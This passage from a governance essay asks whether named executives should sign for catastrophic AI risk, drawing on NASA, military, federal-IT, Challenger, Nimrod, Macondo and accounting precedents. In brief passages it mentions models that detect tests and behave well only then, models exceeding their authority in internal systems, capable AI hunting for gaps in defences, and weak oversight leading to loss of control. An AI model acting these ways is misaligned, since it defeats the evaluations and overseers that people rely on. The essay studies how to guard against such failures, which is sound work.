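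OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, described in The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. Under one guideline, which is close to an acceptance criterion for training, developers should track whether a model detects that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. Setting these thresholds beforehand is sensible, because a model that detects a test may behave well only for that test.

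By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. This gives OpenAI three natural points at which to accept risk. It is less clear who accepts the risk. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but that wording doesn't specify who makes them or when the group must be involved.

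Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and cite researchers who suspect that rules for internal use may be largely absent. According to Israel National News, Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for shipping. This suggests a lower bar for internal use, which is defensible up to a point because employees are few and accountable, and they discovered the failures of the long-running model before customers could.

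For other risks, internal use may be more dangerous than release. Employees can connect a model to the company's code and internal systems, which few customers could do, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI thinks this raises the risk. A model that exceeds its authority could do more damage in those systems than in a customer's chat window. The safety standard for internal use could reasonably be lower than the standard for release when the risk is misuse by strangers, but it should probably be at least as high when the risk is loss of control.

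The closest public example of an acceptance at the start of training is OpenAI's restart, on 28 August, of a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had held back the run after the Hugging Face attack until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment and put them in place. The decision had a date, a reason and a criterion set in advance, but OpenAI's announcement didn't name the person who approved the restart or estimate the remaining risk.

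## Signed risk acceptance in spaceflight, defence, government computing and oil drilling

A NASA project manager who took a safety risk comparable to OpenAI's August restart would have had to sign for it, as would a specialist from outside the project. The US armed forces and federal agencies also have written rules on who may accept a risk. These rules are mostly stricter about who signs than anything AI developers publish. But their record is mixed, and some of the worst accidents in hazardous industries happened despite the required signatures.

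### NASA: the manager, the technical authority and the people at risk

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes a single person, never a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk. It applies to NASA staff, and to contractors only as far as their contracts provide.

Suppose a project manager wants to fly a spacecraft with a valve that failed one of its tests. Before signing to accept the risk, the manager has to document the technical case for flying, the assumptions behind it, the acceptance criteria and the reasons. The document also has to evaluate the aggregate risk, meaning the valve's risk together with the others the project has accepted. For a risk to safety, the manager must also show that the project has done everything practical to remove or reduce it, which is close to the ALARP test.

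A technical authority must also sign. NASA gives this role to specialists in engineering, safety or health, whose authority is separate from the project's. They state whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager is senior enough to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. The last judgement matters most because it means they can refuse a risk that is too high, even if the project has estimated it correctly.

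If the technical authority refuses to agree to the risk, the decision goes one level up the hierarchy, to someone who may be under less pressure from that project's schedule. If the technical authority agrees, the manager still has to report the acceptance one level up. NASA wants someone at that level to track the total risk, which would let the organisation notice when several individually acceptable risks add up to a large one.

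When a NASA flight puts people at risk, somebody also has to consent on their behalf. Astronauts and pilots are represented by their official spokesperson and the managers above them, and the general public by NASA's Administrator. The public's consent is weak because the Administrator runs the agency proposing the flight, but the public can at least see who gave it.

NASA has no fixed level of risk that it automatically rejects. Its "risk acceptance criterion" determines whether a manager has the authority to accept a risk. If accepting the risk would put the project's agreed safety requirements in doubt, the manager must pass the decision to a higher level or renegotiate the requirements. Relaxing a safety requirement also counts as accepting a risk and requires the same signatures.

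NASA applies this rule to any decision that implicitly accepts a safety risk, such as cancelling a planned test, waiving a safety rule or starting a project's next phase. Such a rule would probably cover some of the AI decisions described earlier. A NASA manager who relaxed a safety threshold, as Google's staff may do with an alert threshold, would have to sign for the extra risk. So, presumably, would a manager who switched off safeguards to run a test.

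A NASA risk acceptance stands for as long as its assumptions hold, with no standard expiry date. The manager records how often someone will review those assumptions. If the manager accepted a valve's risk because the spacecraft would carry no crew, a decision to add a crew would mean reconsidering the acceptance.

Under NASA's rules, when one part of the agency takes delivery of a system from a contractor, it takes on the remaining risks, including those the contractor had accepted. Its own technical authority must evaluate these risks independently. Most companies that build products on someone else's AI model couldn't make such an evaluation, because they can't see which risks the developer accepted.

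NASA makes some allowance for the time this paperwork takes. Managers of low-cost, low-priority missions can leave most formal risk acceptances until major milestones, but not those that concern the safety of staff or the public. NASA also says it doesn't want the full process used for every minor risk.

### US defence: graver risks go to more senior people

The US armed forces choose who signs for a risk according to its size. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, dates from 2012, and the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the amended edition now in force. An analyst assigns each hazard one of four severity categories and one of five probability levels. A sixth level is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warning signs cannot move a hazard to that level. A table then converts the severity and probability into a High, Serious,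 Medium or Low risk.

The standard leaves the choice of signer to separate instructions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads weapons buying for a service such as the Army, or to the equivalent official for the whole department. Together, the two documents give this result for any hazard that could kill someone:

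| Probability of the accident | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | Component acquisition executive, or the department-wide equivalent |
| Remote ("unlikely, but possible") | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| Improbable (generally below 1 in a million) | Medium | Programme manager |

A user representative must concur before anyone can accept a Serious or High risk. When a system goes into service, this is the command or agency that represents its users. For a test, it is the one responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. The Department of Defense sensibly requires the representative to be at the same level as the person accepting the risk, since someone of lower rank would find it hard to refuse.

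The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition is as circular as Google's "acceptable level", but the defence rules at least specify who the authority is.

These rules apply earlier than most AI developers' rules. Someone must accept a known risk before the system exposes people, equipment or surroundings to it, even in tests. According to slides from a 2012 conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment, so one hazard may need several acceptances. The authorities must also accept the risk again if accident reports or experience with similar systems show that it is larger or smaller than they thought.

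The table works much less well for catastrophes. Like many scoring grids, it has a top severity category with no upper limit, which here begins at one death or $10 million in losses. Compare two hazards:

- a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death, which is an expected 0.0001 deaths
- a chance just under 1 in a million of killing a million people, which is an expected toll of almost one death

If analysts call the first hazard's probability "remote", the hazard is rated Serious and goes to the executive. The second hazard's probability is "improbable", so it is rated Medium and a programme manager can accept it, although its expected death toll is nearly 10,000 times as large. This probably matters little for a truck or a radar, because neither could kill a million people. An AI developer that copied the table would need to add higher severity categories.

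### Software with no failure record

The standard's treatment of software is its most useful part for AI. The Department of Defense says that the chance of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best, and can't be estimated from historical data. Analysts therefore rate software by how much control it has, instead of by its probability of failure. The five categories range from software that has no effect on safety to software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nobody can reliably step in before an accident.

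The software's category and the severity of the possible accident determine how much checking the programme must do. For fully autonomous software that could kill someone, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it hasn't specified or finished this work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept a High risk.

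A frontier AI model used as an autonomous agent would probably be rated High under this rule. Engineers can read the code that runs a model, but they can't work out from its weights how it will behave in a new situation, so the design analysis would remain incomplete. The decision would then go to the most senior signer because evidence was missing. Developers' frameworks mostly start from the opposite assumption, requiring stronger safeguards only once a model appears to have reached a threshold. OpenAI comes closer to the military rule by treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out.

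The standard may change. NDIA slides from 2024 report that a working group found 62 gaps in it. The slides also outline a possible successor.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs* also announces a change to the program executive officers, whose job included accepting Serious risks. "Portfolio acquisition executives" have replaced them in all 17 portfolios. The change took effect on 4 July 2026, and AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous for now. The Pentagon wants the new executives to trade requirements against each other to deliver weapons on time. Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's acquisition chief described a shift from compliance to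 "calculated risk-taking". If the new executives also inherit the job of accepting Serious risks, the people who sign for safety will be under more pressure to deliver quickly, and the user representative's agreement will matter more.

### Federal computing: one official accepts the risk for everyone

US federal agencies authorise a computer system before they put it into operation. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) assigns this decision to a senior manager called the authorising official. Assessors test the safeguards and report on them, and other officials advise. The authorising official can delegate most of the preparation, but not the decision or the signature.

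The official who signs explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals, to other organisations and to "the Nation", in the wording reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*. The individuals and other organisations do not have to agree. The official usually also controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports, and so can pay for a missing safeguard but also has a reason to want the system running.

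Under an older version of the rule, given in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, authorisation was "an inherently federal responsibility", so a contractor could build and operate a government system but only a federal official could accept the risk. AI developers are private companies that accept risks to the public on their own authority.

An authorisation can have an end date or continue for as long as the agency monitors the system and the official stays satisfied with the results. A significant change can reopen it. For cloud services that the government buys, the authorising official approves in advance the types of change that would affect the risk.

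Agencies draw a boundary around each system to make clear which equipment and software the official answers for. This would be difficult with a general-purpose AI model. Its developer could draw a boundary around the servers it runs on, but thousands of customers may have connected the model to their own systems, where much of the risk lies.

### Challenger: the signature that NASA asked for

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in the cold. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, published its report that June.

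In 1982 NASA concluded that it couldn't count on the second O-ring in the shuttle's booster joints as a backup, so a single seal failure could destroy the shuttle. The following March it waived its own requirement for a backup and kept flying. In 1985, after a flight came back with severe damage to a seal, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had no system requiring all levels of management to consider such waivers.

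Someone with the authority to do so explicitly approved each waiver. But the exception became routine and the people at the top didn't hear about it, so the waivers had the effect of implicit acceptance.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed and faxed it.

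Kilminster's page stated that the O-rings would be about 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that colder rings would be harder and slower to seal, and that more gas might get past the first ring. It recommended launching on the grounds that the second ring would hold if the first did not. The document named its signer, described the danger and gave reasons for launching, but it did not estimate how likely the joint was to fail or set a criterion the joint had to meet.

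McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch because NASA needed only a signature from the company, and someone else could supply it. The senior officials who made the final launch decision never learned of the argument. Under NASA's present rules, a refusal by a NASA technical authority would have sent the decision to a higher level. McDonald worked for a contractor, so the rules would have helped only if that authority had agreed with him.

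Even a numerical estimate might not have helped, depending on who made it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. As with Astra's clean test runs, this record couldn't rule out a fairly high risk, here up to about 12% a flight, and it didn't support management's estimate. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

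The second was the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. Investigators found that the shuttle programme had more than 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and that more than a third of them had gone ten years without review. They recommended an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. The second signature in today's rules comes from that recommendation, and the share of waivers left unreviewed is the best argument for the review interval.

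### Nimrod and the duty holders

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his account, almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work only documented what they already believed. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading the reports. The Ministry's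 project team then classified the fire risk from the duct as tolerable.

The Nimrod had a structured safety argument, an independent reviewer and an official classification of the residual risk, but the accident review concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. An AI developer could have all three and fail in the same way. A long record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if the dangerous condition has been present throughout, as the Nimrod's duct was, and nothing has yet triggered it.

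Haddon-Cave also found that responsibility for airworthiness had become so diffuse that it was hard to say who was in charge. The Ministry of Defence responded by creating an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010, and by appointing "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. They must ensure that this risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and must halt flying if it isn't.

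British military aviation has three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder is typically the commander of an air station, who sees the flying every day. The operating duty holder is a more senior officer responsible for a larger force, and the senior duty holder is the head of the service. If the station commander can't reduce a risk far enough, the next level up decides whether to accept it and whether to spend more money. Engineers and project teams advise the duty holders on whether the aircraft is airworthy, and the regulator sets and enforces the rules, but none of them accepts the risk on the duty holders' behalf.

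Unlike a signature on a single decision, this duty comes with the job and lasts as long as the officer holds it. An officer who takes over an air station becomes responsible for its risks, including those a predecessor signed for. A similar rule might suit AI developers, which keep old models in service while the staff who approved them move on. The disadvantage is that the person who answers for the risk also has a mission to carry out.

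### Macondo: a register of costs and delays

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The Chief Counsel to the presidential commission on the disaster reported in 2011 that BP's risk register for the Macondo well assessed risks for their effect on cost and schedule, not on safety. This was roughly what the team had designed the register to do. Such a register could show how many days a cementing problem might delay the work, but not whether it could kill the crew.

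It also missed much of what happened in the last weeks. The commission listed a series of decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk, most of which also saved time, and found no sign that the companies had put them through a comprehensive risk analysis or peer review. One decision concerned centralisers, devices that keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP's team used six, although the cementing contractor's model had called for 21. The investigators couldn't show that this caused the blowout. In emails, engineers debated the extra centralisers and the time they would take, and one of them concluded that the job would probably be fine, but nobody had to sign for the decision to use fewer.

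The final failure was similar. On the day of the explosion, the crew and BP's managers on the rig ran a pressure test to check whether the cement had sealed the well. The readings indicated that it hadn't, but they accepted an alternative explanation and continued work. They had no written criterion for passing the test, so they decided for themselves what counted as a pass.

Unlike BP, AI developers have frameworks that concentrate on catastrophic harm. They are more likely to repeat BP's failure in their internal records, where a project's register may track launch delays while a separate safety team keeps its own list. An auditor could check quite easily by looking at which harms the project team's register has columns for.

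### Whether personal sign-off changes outcomes

None of these cases shows whether signatures prevent accidents. Inquiries study the launches and wells that went wrong, and rarely count the times when a manager who was asked to sign for a risk fixed it instead. No study seems to compare accident rates at similar organisations with and without personal risk acceptance. NASA changed its management, engineering and budget after each disaster, so a better record afterwards couldn't be credited to the second signature.

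The nearest evidence comes from accounting, where the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company to certify personally that its reports contain no material misstatement and that they have evaluated its internal controls. A wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are far stronger than any attached to an AI developer's approval of a risk.

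Evidence is mixed on whether investors value signed certification of company accounts. In the summer of 2002, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the certifications had little effect on the stock market. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that shares in the banking groups she studied rose when their executives certified. Both could be right, since outsiders find a bank's accounts unusually hard to judge and may have learned more from a signature there. Share prices reflect what investors believed about the accounts, not whether the signature made them more accurate.

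Studies of companies' accounts are more relevant. In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies reported more cautiously after the certification requirement, in particular by recognising losses sooner. We would expect this if signing makes people careful.

Executives can make profits look better through accounting estimates, or by changing what the business does, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that the first method became less common after the Act and the second more common. Cutting research doesn't make the accounts false, so an executive who does it can still sign honestly. If AI executives had to sign only for public releases, risk might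 similarly shift into internal use.

The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required audits of internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse, so nobody can separate the effect of the signature from these other influences. The signature also didn't make convictions easy to get. The chief executive of HealthSouth, the first to face charges under the certification rule, was acquitted in 2005, although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

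If lessons from accounting carry over at all, I think signatures backed by penalties probably make people more careful about what they sign for.

### Where AI differs

Accounting errors are common enough to count, and an auditor can often establish the right figure later. Drilling companies have records of thousands of wells. AI developers have no record of catastrophes, and an incident with one model may be a poor guide to the risks of its successor. The people who sign risk acceptances at AI developers therefore have much weaker grounds for any risk estimate than a drilling manager has.

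For deliberate attacks, whose frequency is also hard to estimate, NASA recommends stating a conditional likelihood, which is the chance of harm if a given kind of attacker is present. A developer could use red-team tests to estimate that a skilled attacker has, say, a 2% chance of getting past every safeguard. This avoids guessing how many attackers exist, but whoever accepts the risk still has to consider that number, because if ten such attackers tried independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

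AI developers also have no equivalent of NASA's technical authorities, whose signature NASA requires and whose refusal automatically goes to someone more senior. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, and Anthropic's policy has no such route for a disagreement between its two officers. The difference isn't simply that AI developers employ their reviewers, since NASA employs its technical authorities too. A developer could copy most of NASA's arrangement without waiting for a law. But when the chief executive accepts the risk, the only level above is the board, which would have to be willing and able to judge a technical dispute in the days before a launch.

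The people exposed to the risk are also in a different position. Soldiers have a user representative of equal rank to the person who signs, and astronauts have a spokesperson. Astronauts also chose a dangerous job, as did soldiers in countries without conscription. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have made no such choice, and many live in countries where the developer has no office. NASA's Administrator, who consents for the public, is a government official who answers to an elected president, whereas the chief executive of an AI developer answers to a board and its investors.

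## Arguments for and against requiring a signed acceptance

The older fields' mixed record doesn't settle whether someone at an AI developer should have to sign for a catastrophic risk. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Someone who goes ahead knowing of a risk accepts it.
2. If nobody records the acceptance, nobody can be held to it.
3. A named person who has to state an estimate and reasons makes a better decision.
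4. Other people can later compare the record with events.
5. The signer is entitled to accept the risk for the people exposed to it.

The first four premises support keeping a record with a name on it. The fifth is by far the weakest, and the argument needs it only if the signature is supposed to make running the risk legitimate.

### Going ahead as acceptance

A rule requiring signed acceptance needs a minimum level of risk below which it doesn't apply. In the everyday sense, someone who knows of a risk and goes ahead has accepted it, but nobody should have to sign for every such risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that anyone who crosses a street runs some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

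HSE's floor for one person's yearly risk of death, 1 in a million, is no use here. A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive gives, in Häggström's calculation, an expected toll of

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths,

which is a great many for one product launch. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Even so, a floor for catastrophic risk would have to be much lower than the one for a gas boiler.

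The word "knowing" is a bigger problem, because a rule that covers only known risks gives executives a reason not to ask about others. An engineer may know about a flaw that the executive who approves the launch has never heard of, in which case the executive hasn't accepted that risk. A signing rule can remove the reason not to ask by making the signer state whom they asked and what they heard.

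The rule can also cover risks that nobody has identified. Collman and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate, say, a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes it hasn't anticipated. The estimate is crude, but once the developer records it, someone has to decide whether 5% is acceptable.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this "the problem of many hands". The release of an AI model is similar. Researchers train the model, testers evaluate it, a security team protects it, a product team sets the release date and an executive approves the launch. If the release goes badly, each of them can truthfully say that other people's work contributed too.

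Thompson wanted to hold individuals responsible for what they had contributed and could have known, rather than blame everyone collectively or blame whoever is at the top, whatever they knew. A signed record helps with this because it preserves who knew what on the day of the decision.

Still, people and companies can sometimes be held to unrecorded decisions. Investigators of the Macondo blowout reconstructed a lot from engineers' emails, and a court can find a company liable without identifying the person who made the mistake. A record mainly makes investigations faster and cheaper, and lets people ask questions before an accident as well as after one.

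After the worst catastrophes there might be no functioning court or inquiry, so punishment can't be the main reason to require a signature for such risks. The requirement has to improve decisions beforehand or help people learn from near misses.

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. Suppose a company's chief executive sets the launch date and the safety budget, but its head of safety has to sign for the residual risk. After an accident, the company dismisses the head of safety without changing the deadline and budget that made the accident likely.

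To make scapegoating harder, the rule should require the signature of someone who could have delayed the launch or paid for another safeguard. The record should also name the people who advised the signer, including any who disagreed. A determined company could still appoint a signer who has broad powers on paper but little influence in practice.

Personal liability may also make signers too cautious. A signer who would lose their career over an accident, and gain nothing from a successful launch, has a reason to refuse even a model that would help hospitals fix security flaws. Requiring signers to explain refusals as well as approvals would expose some of this excess caution. For risks of mass deaths, a bias towards caution is probably better than a bias towards approval.

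### Whether accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, drew on 190 works to review how people judge and choose when they expect to justify themselves to others. They found that the effect of accountability depends heavily on when people learn that they are accountable, and to whom.

People who haven't yet formed an opinion tend to become more self-critical when they learn they will have to justify one to an audience whose views they don't know. They look for objections because they can't tell which ones will come up. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them, which takes less effort. People who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they did.

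Even under good conditions, accountability reduces some errors and increases others. For example, people who expect to justify a prediction may give more weight to irrelevant details because they are trying to use all the information they have.

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the review, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

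A chief executive who signs on the evening before a launch meets almost none of these conditions. They may have already announced the date, they know roughly what their investors want, and they have months of public statements to defend. Signing would probably do more good if the company named the signer before training began and had them write down their own estimate of the risk before seeing anyone's recommendation. An outside reviewer chosen by lot could then question them, so that they couldn't prepare for a particular person's views. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive decides after receiving the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

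Most of the research took place in laboratories, and working managers may behave differently. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment published in 1999, put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. An AI executive who answers mainly to investors might likewise write reasons that investors will like.

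Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for a process from accountability for an outcome. Someone accountable for a process has to explain how they reached the decision. Someone accountable for an outcome is judged on what happened, which works badly for rare disasters. An executive who runs a 5% risk of catastrophe ten times has a

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

chance of getting away with it every time, and would look like a good judge of risk. A requirement to state an estimate and reasons is therefore more useful than a promise to take the blame.

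Later reviews have been just as cautious about accountability. Hall (2015) cites evidence that too much or too little of it can do harm. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considered whether more accountability would improve American intelligence work after the failures over 9/11 and Iraq's weapons. It called accountability "no panacea" and called for controlled field trials before agencies adopted any version of it.

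A famous experiment on signatures supports this caution. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before they start, than at the bottom. In their field test, a car insurer's customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the end, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

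In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they couldn't replicate the effect. In 2021 independent researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance figures, and the journal retracted the paper. Even if the result had held, it would have been about honesty in reporting mileage, which drivers can read off a dial, whereas executives can be honest about a catastrophic risk and still be badly wrong.

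Signing can also become a formality. A chief executive who signs 300 risk acceptances a year and spends half an hour on each needs 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Few would keep that up, and most would eventually sign with little review. The Nimrod's safety case shows that a much longer document can also become a formality.

The best protection against careless signing is probably to require few signatures and make each one take some work. A developer could reserve the chief executive's signature for its total catastrophic risk and for any single risk close to its limit, and require the signer to write the reasons personally. The signer can still be careless, but that is harder when they have to write the reasons than when they only have to sign.

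The claim that signing improves decisions is plausible only for some kinds of signing. The conditions under which signing helps are fairly well known, but a hurried approval just before a launch meets few of them.

### Estimates that would be guesses

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish five things:

- the total risk they expect to cause
- how reliable their safeguards are
- how often their tests miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm, and what balance between the two they will accept
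- the most residual risk they would run
- how they arrived at each number

A developer that justifies the risk by pointing to benefits should estimate the benefits too. It should then either stop or state explicitly why continuing is worthwhile. Collman and colleagues don't ask for a signature, but their list covers most of what a signer would need to know.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI development, called on companies that are trying to build superintelligent AI to calculate the chance that people will lose control of it. He argued that governments would be more willing to agree on international safety rules if several companies published such estimates.

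Tegmark calls this number the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. In her account, a named person set a tolerance in advance and then compared an estimate with it.

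Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability, because he thought the event was physically impossible. The surviving technical report is dated 1946, a year after the test. Häggström quotes its last sentence, which calls for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. That report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources but that the risks needed more research, and the work went ahead in both cases.

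Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant was above 90%. It drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues at MIT, which modelled weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones. In the paper's numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale. A chess player with that lead would expect to score about 10 points out of 11.

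Getting from there to 90% requires further assumptions, such as how often people would build systems that much more capable than their overseers and whether one failure would be final. The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate how quickly burning nitrogen would lose heat, but nobody has an equally good theory of what an AI system will do when it is more capable than the people and systems that oversee it.

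Developers make much the same point about numbers in general. Meta wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that the science of evaluation wasn't robust enough to give definitive quantitative measures of a model's risk. Google concedes that its assessments are partly subjective, and OpenAI regards rigorous safety cases as something to aim for. Ziosi and colleagues lend some support, pointing out that there is no historical data on loss of control and that a single risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios, so a simple score could end the discussion too early.

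This is a good reason to put little trust in a number, but a much weaker reason not to write one down, because a developer that calls a residual risk "acceptable" has already judged that it is below some limit. Evidence too poor to support "below 1%" is also too poor to support "acceptable", unless the developer would accept a risk above 1%.

Collman and colleagues add that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different decision from a 0.2% chance. They respond to the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that this is much of the reason to publish them.

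Being unsure also affects the decision in a way that a word like "low" hides. Imagine a signer who thinks the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 10% a year and has no idea which power of ten is right. The middle of that range, on a scale of powers of ten, is 1%. But if the signer spreads their belief evenly over that scale, the average risk is

(10% − 0.1%) / ln(100) ≈ 2.1%.

The average is about twice the middle value because the high possibilities pull it up more than the low ones pull it down. A company with a 1% tolerance would pass if it used the middle value but fail if it used the average. Requiring the signer to give a range at least makes them face this difference.

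Estimates based on tests need particular care when there is an intelligent opponent. Collman and colleagues point out that a defence covering 99% of the ways into a system may stop only 1% of attacks, because attackers look for the gap. They expect a highly capable AI model to do the same. An estimate based on the share of test attacks that failed could then be wrong by a factor of almost a hundred.

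Collman and colleagues also suspect that developers avoid numbers because honest ones would scare investors and make politicians ask whether the companies should exist. The incentive is obvious, but it doesn't show anyone's motive, and Collman and colleagues admit they can only guess how much of the avoidance comes from honest mistakes, habit or calculation. Meta's stated reason would be true whatever its motive.

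### Comparing the record with events

Under the standard on risk assessment techniques that Ziosi and colleagues cite, organisations should compare what they predicted with what happened. This comparison is of little use for the main number in a risk acceptance, the estimated probability of catastrophe. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the true risk is 0.1% a year and 90% if it is 1% a year, so a decade without one is almost no evidence about which estimate was right. It would be stronger evidence against a risk of 10% a year, under which the chance is only 35%, but ten years is a very long time in AI.

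Predictions about smaller events are much easier to check. A signer could state the chance that outsiders will find a way around a given safeguard within three months, or that a test agent will reach a real outside system. If a signer gives each of 40 independent events a 5% chance, about two should happen. If eight happen, the predictions were almost certainly too optimistic, because the chance of eight or more would be below 1 in 1,000 if the 5% figures were right.

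The signer's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on predictions about events such as jailbreaks, so a poor record on these predictions is a reason to distrust the estimate. A good record is weaker evidence in its favour, because a signer who is right about jailbreaks may still be wrong about pandemics. Checking these predictions against what happened also requires data from outside the company. Ziosi and colleagues find that information on where customers use models, what they do with them and what harm results is patchy and mostly provided voluntarily.

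### Written estimates in court

A company's lawyers might object to signed risk acceptance because a written risk estimate can become evidence against the company. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), the standard study, describes such a case. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi attributes the award partly to General Motors' analysis comparing the risk of burns with the cost of changing the design.

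Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler had examined the latch and decided not to change it. A better latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the death of a child they have heard about, and forget how unlikely the accident was.

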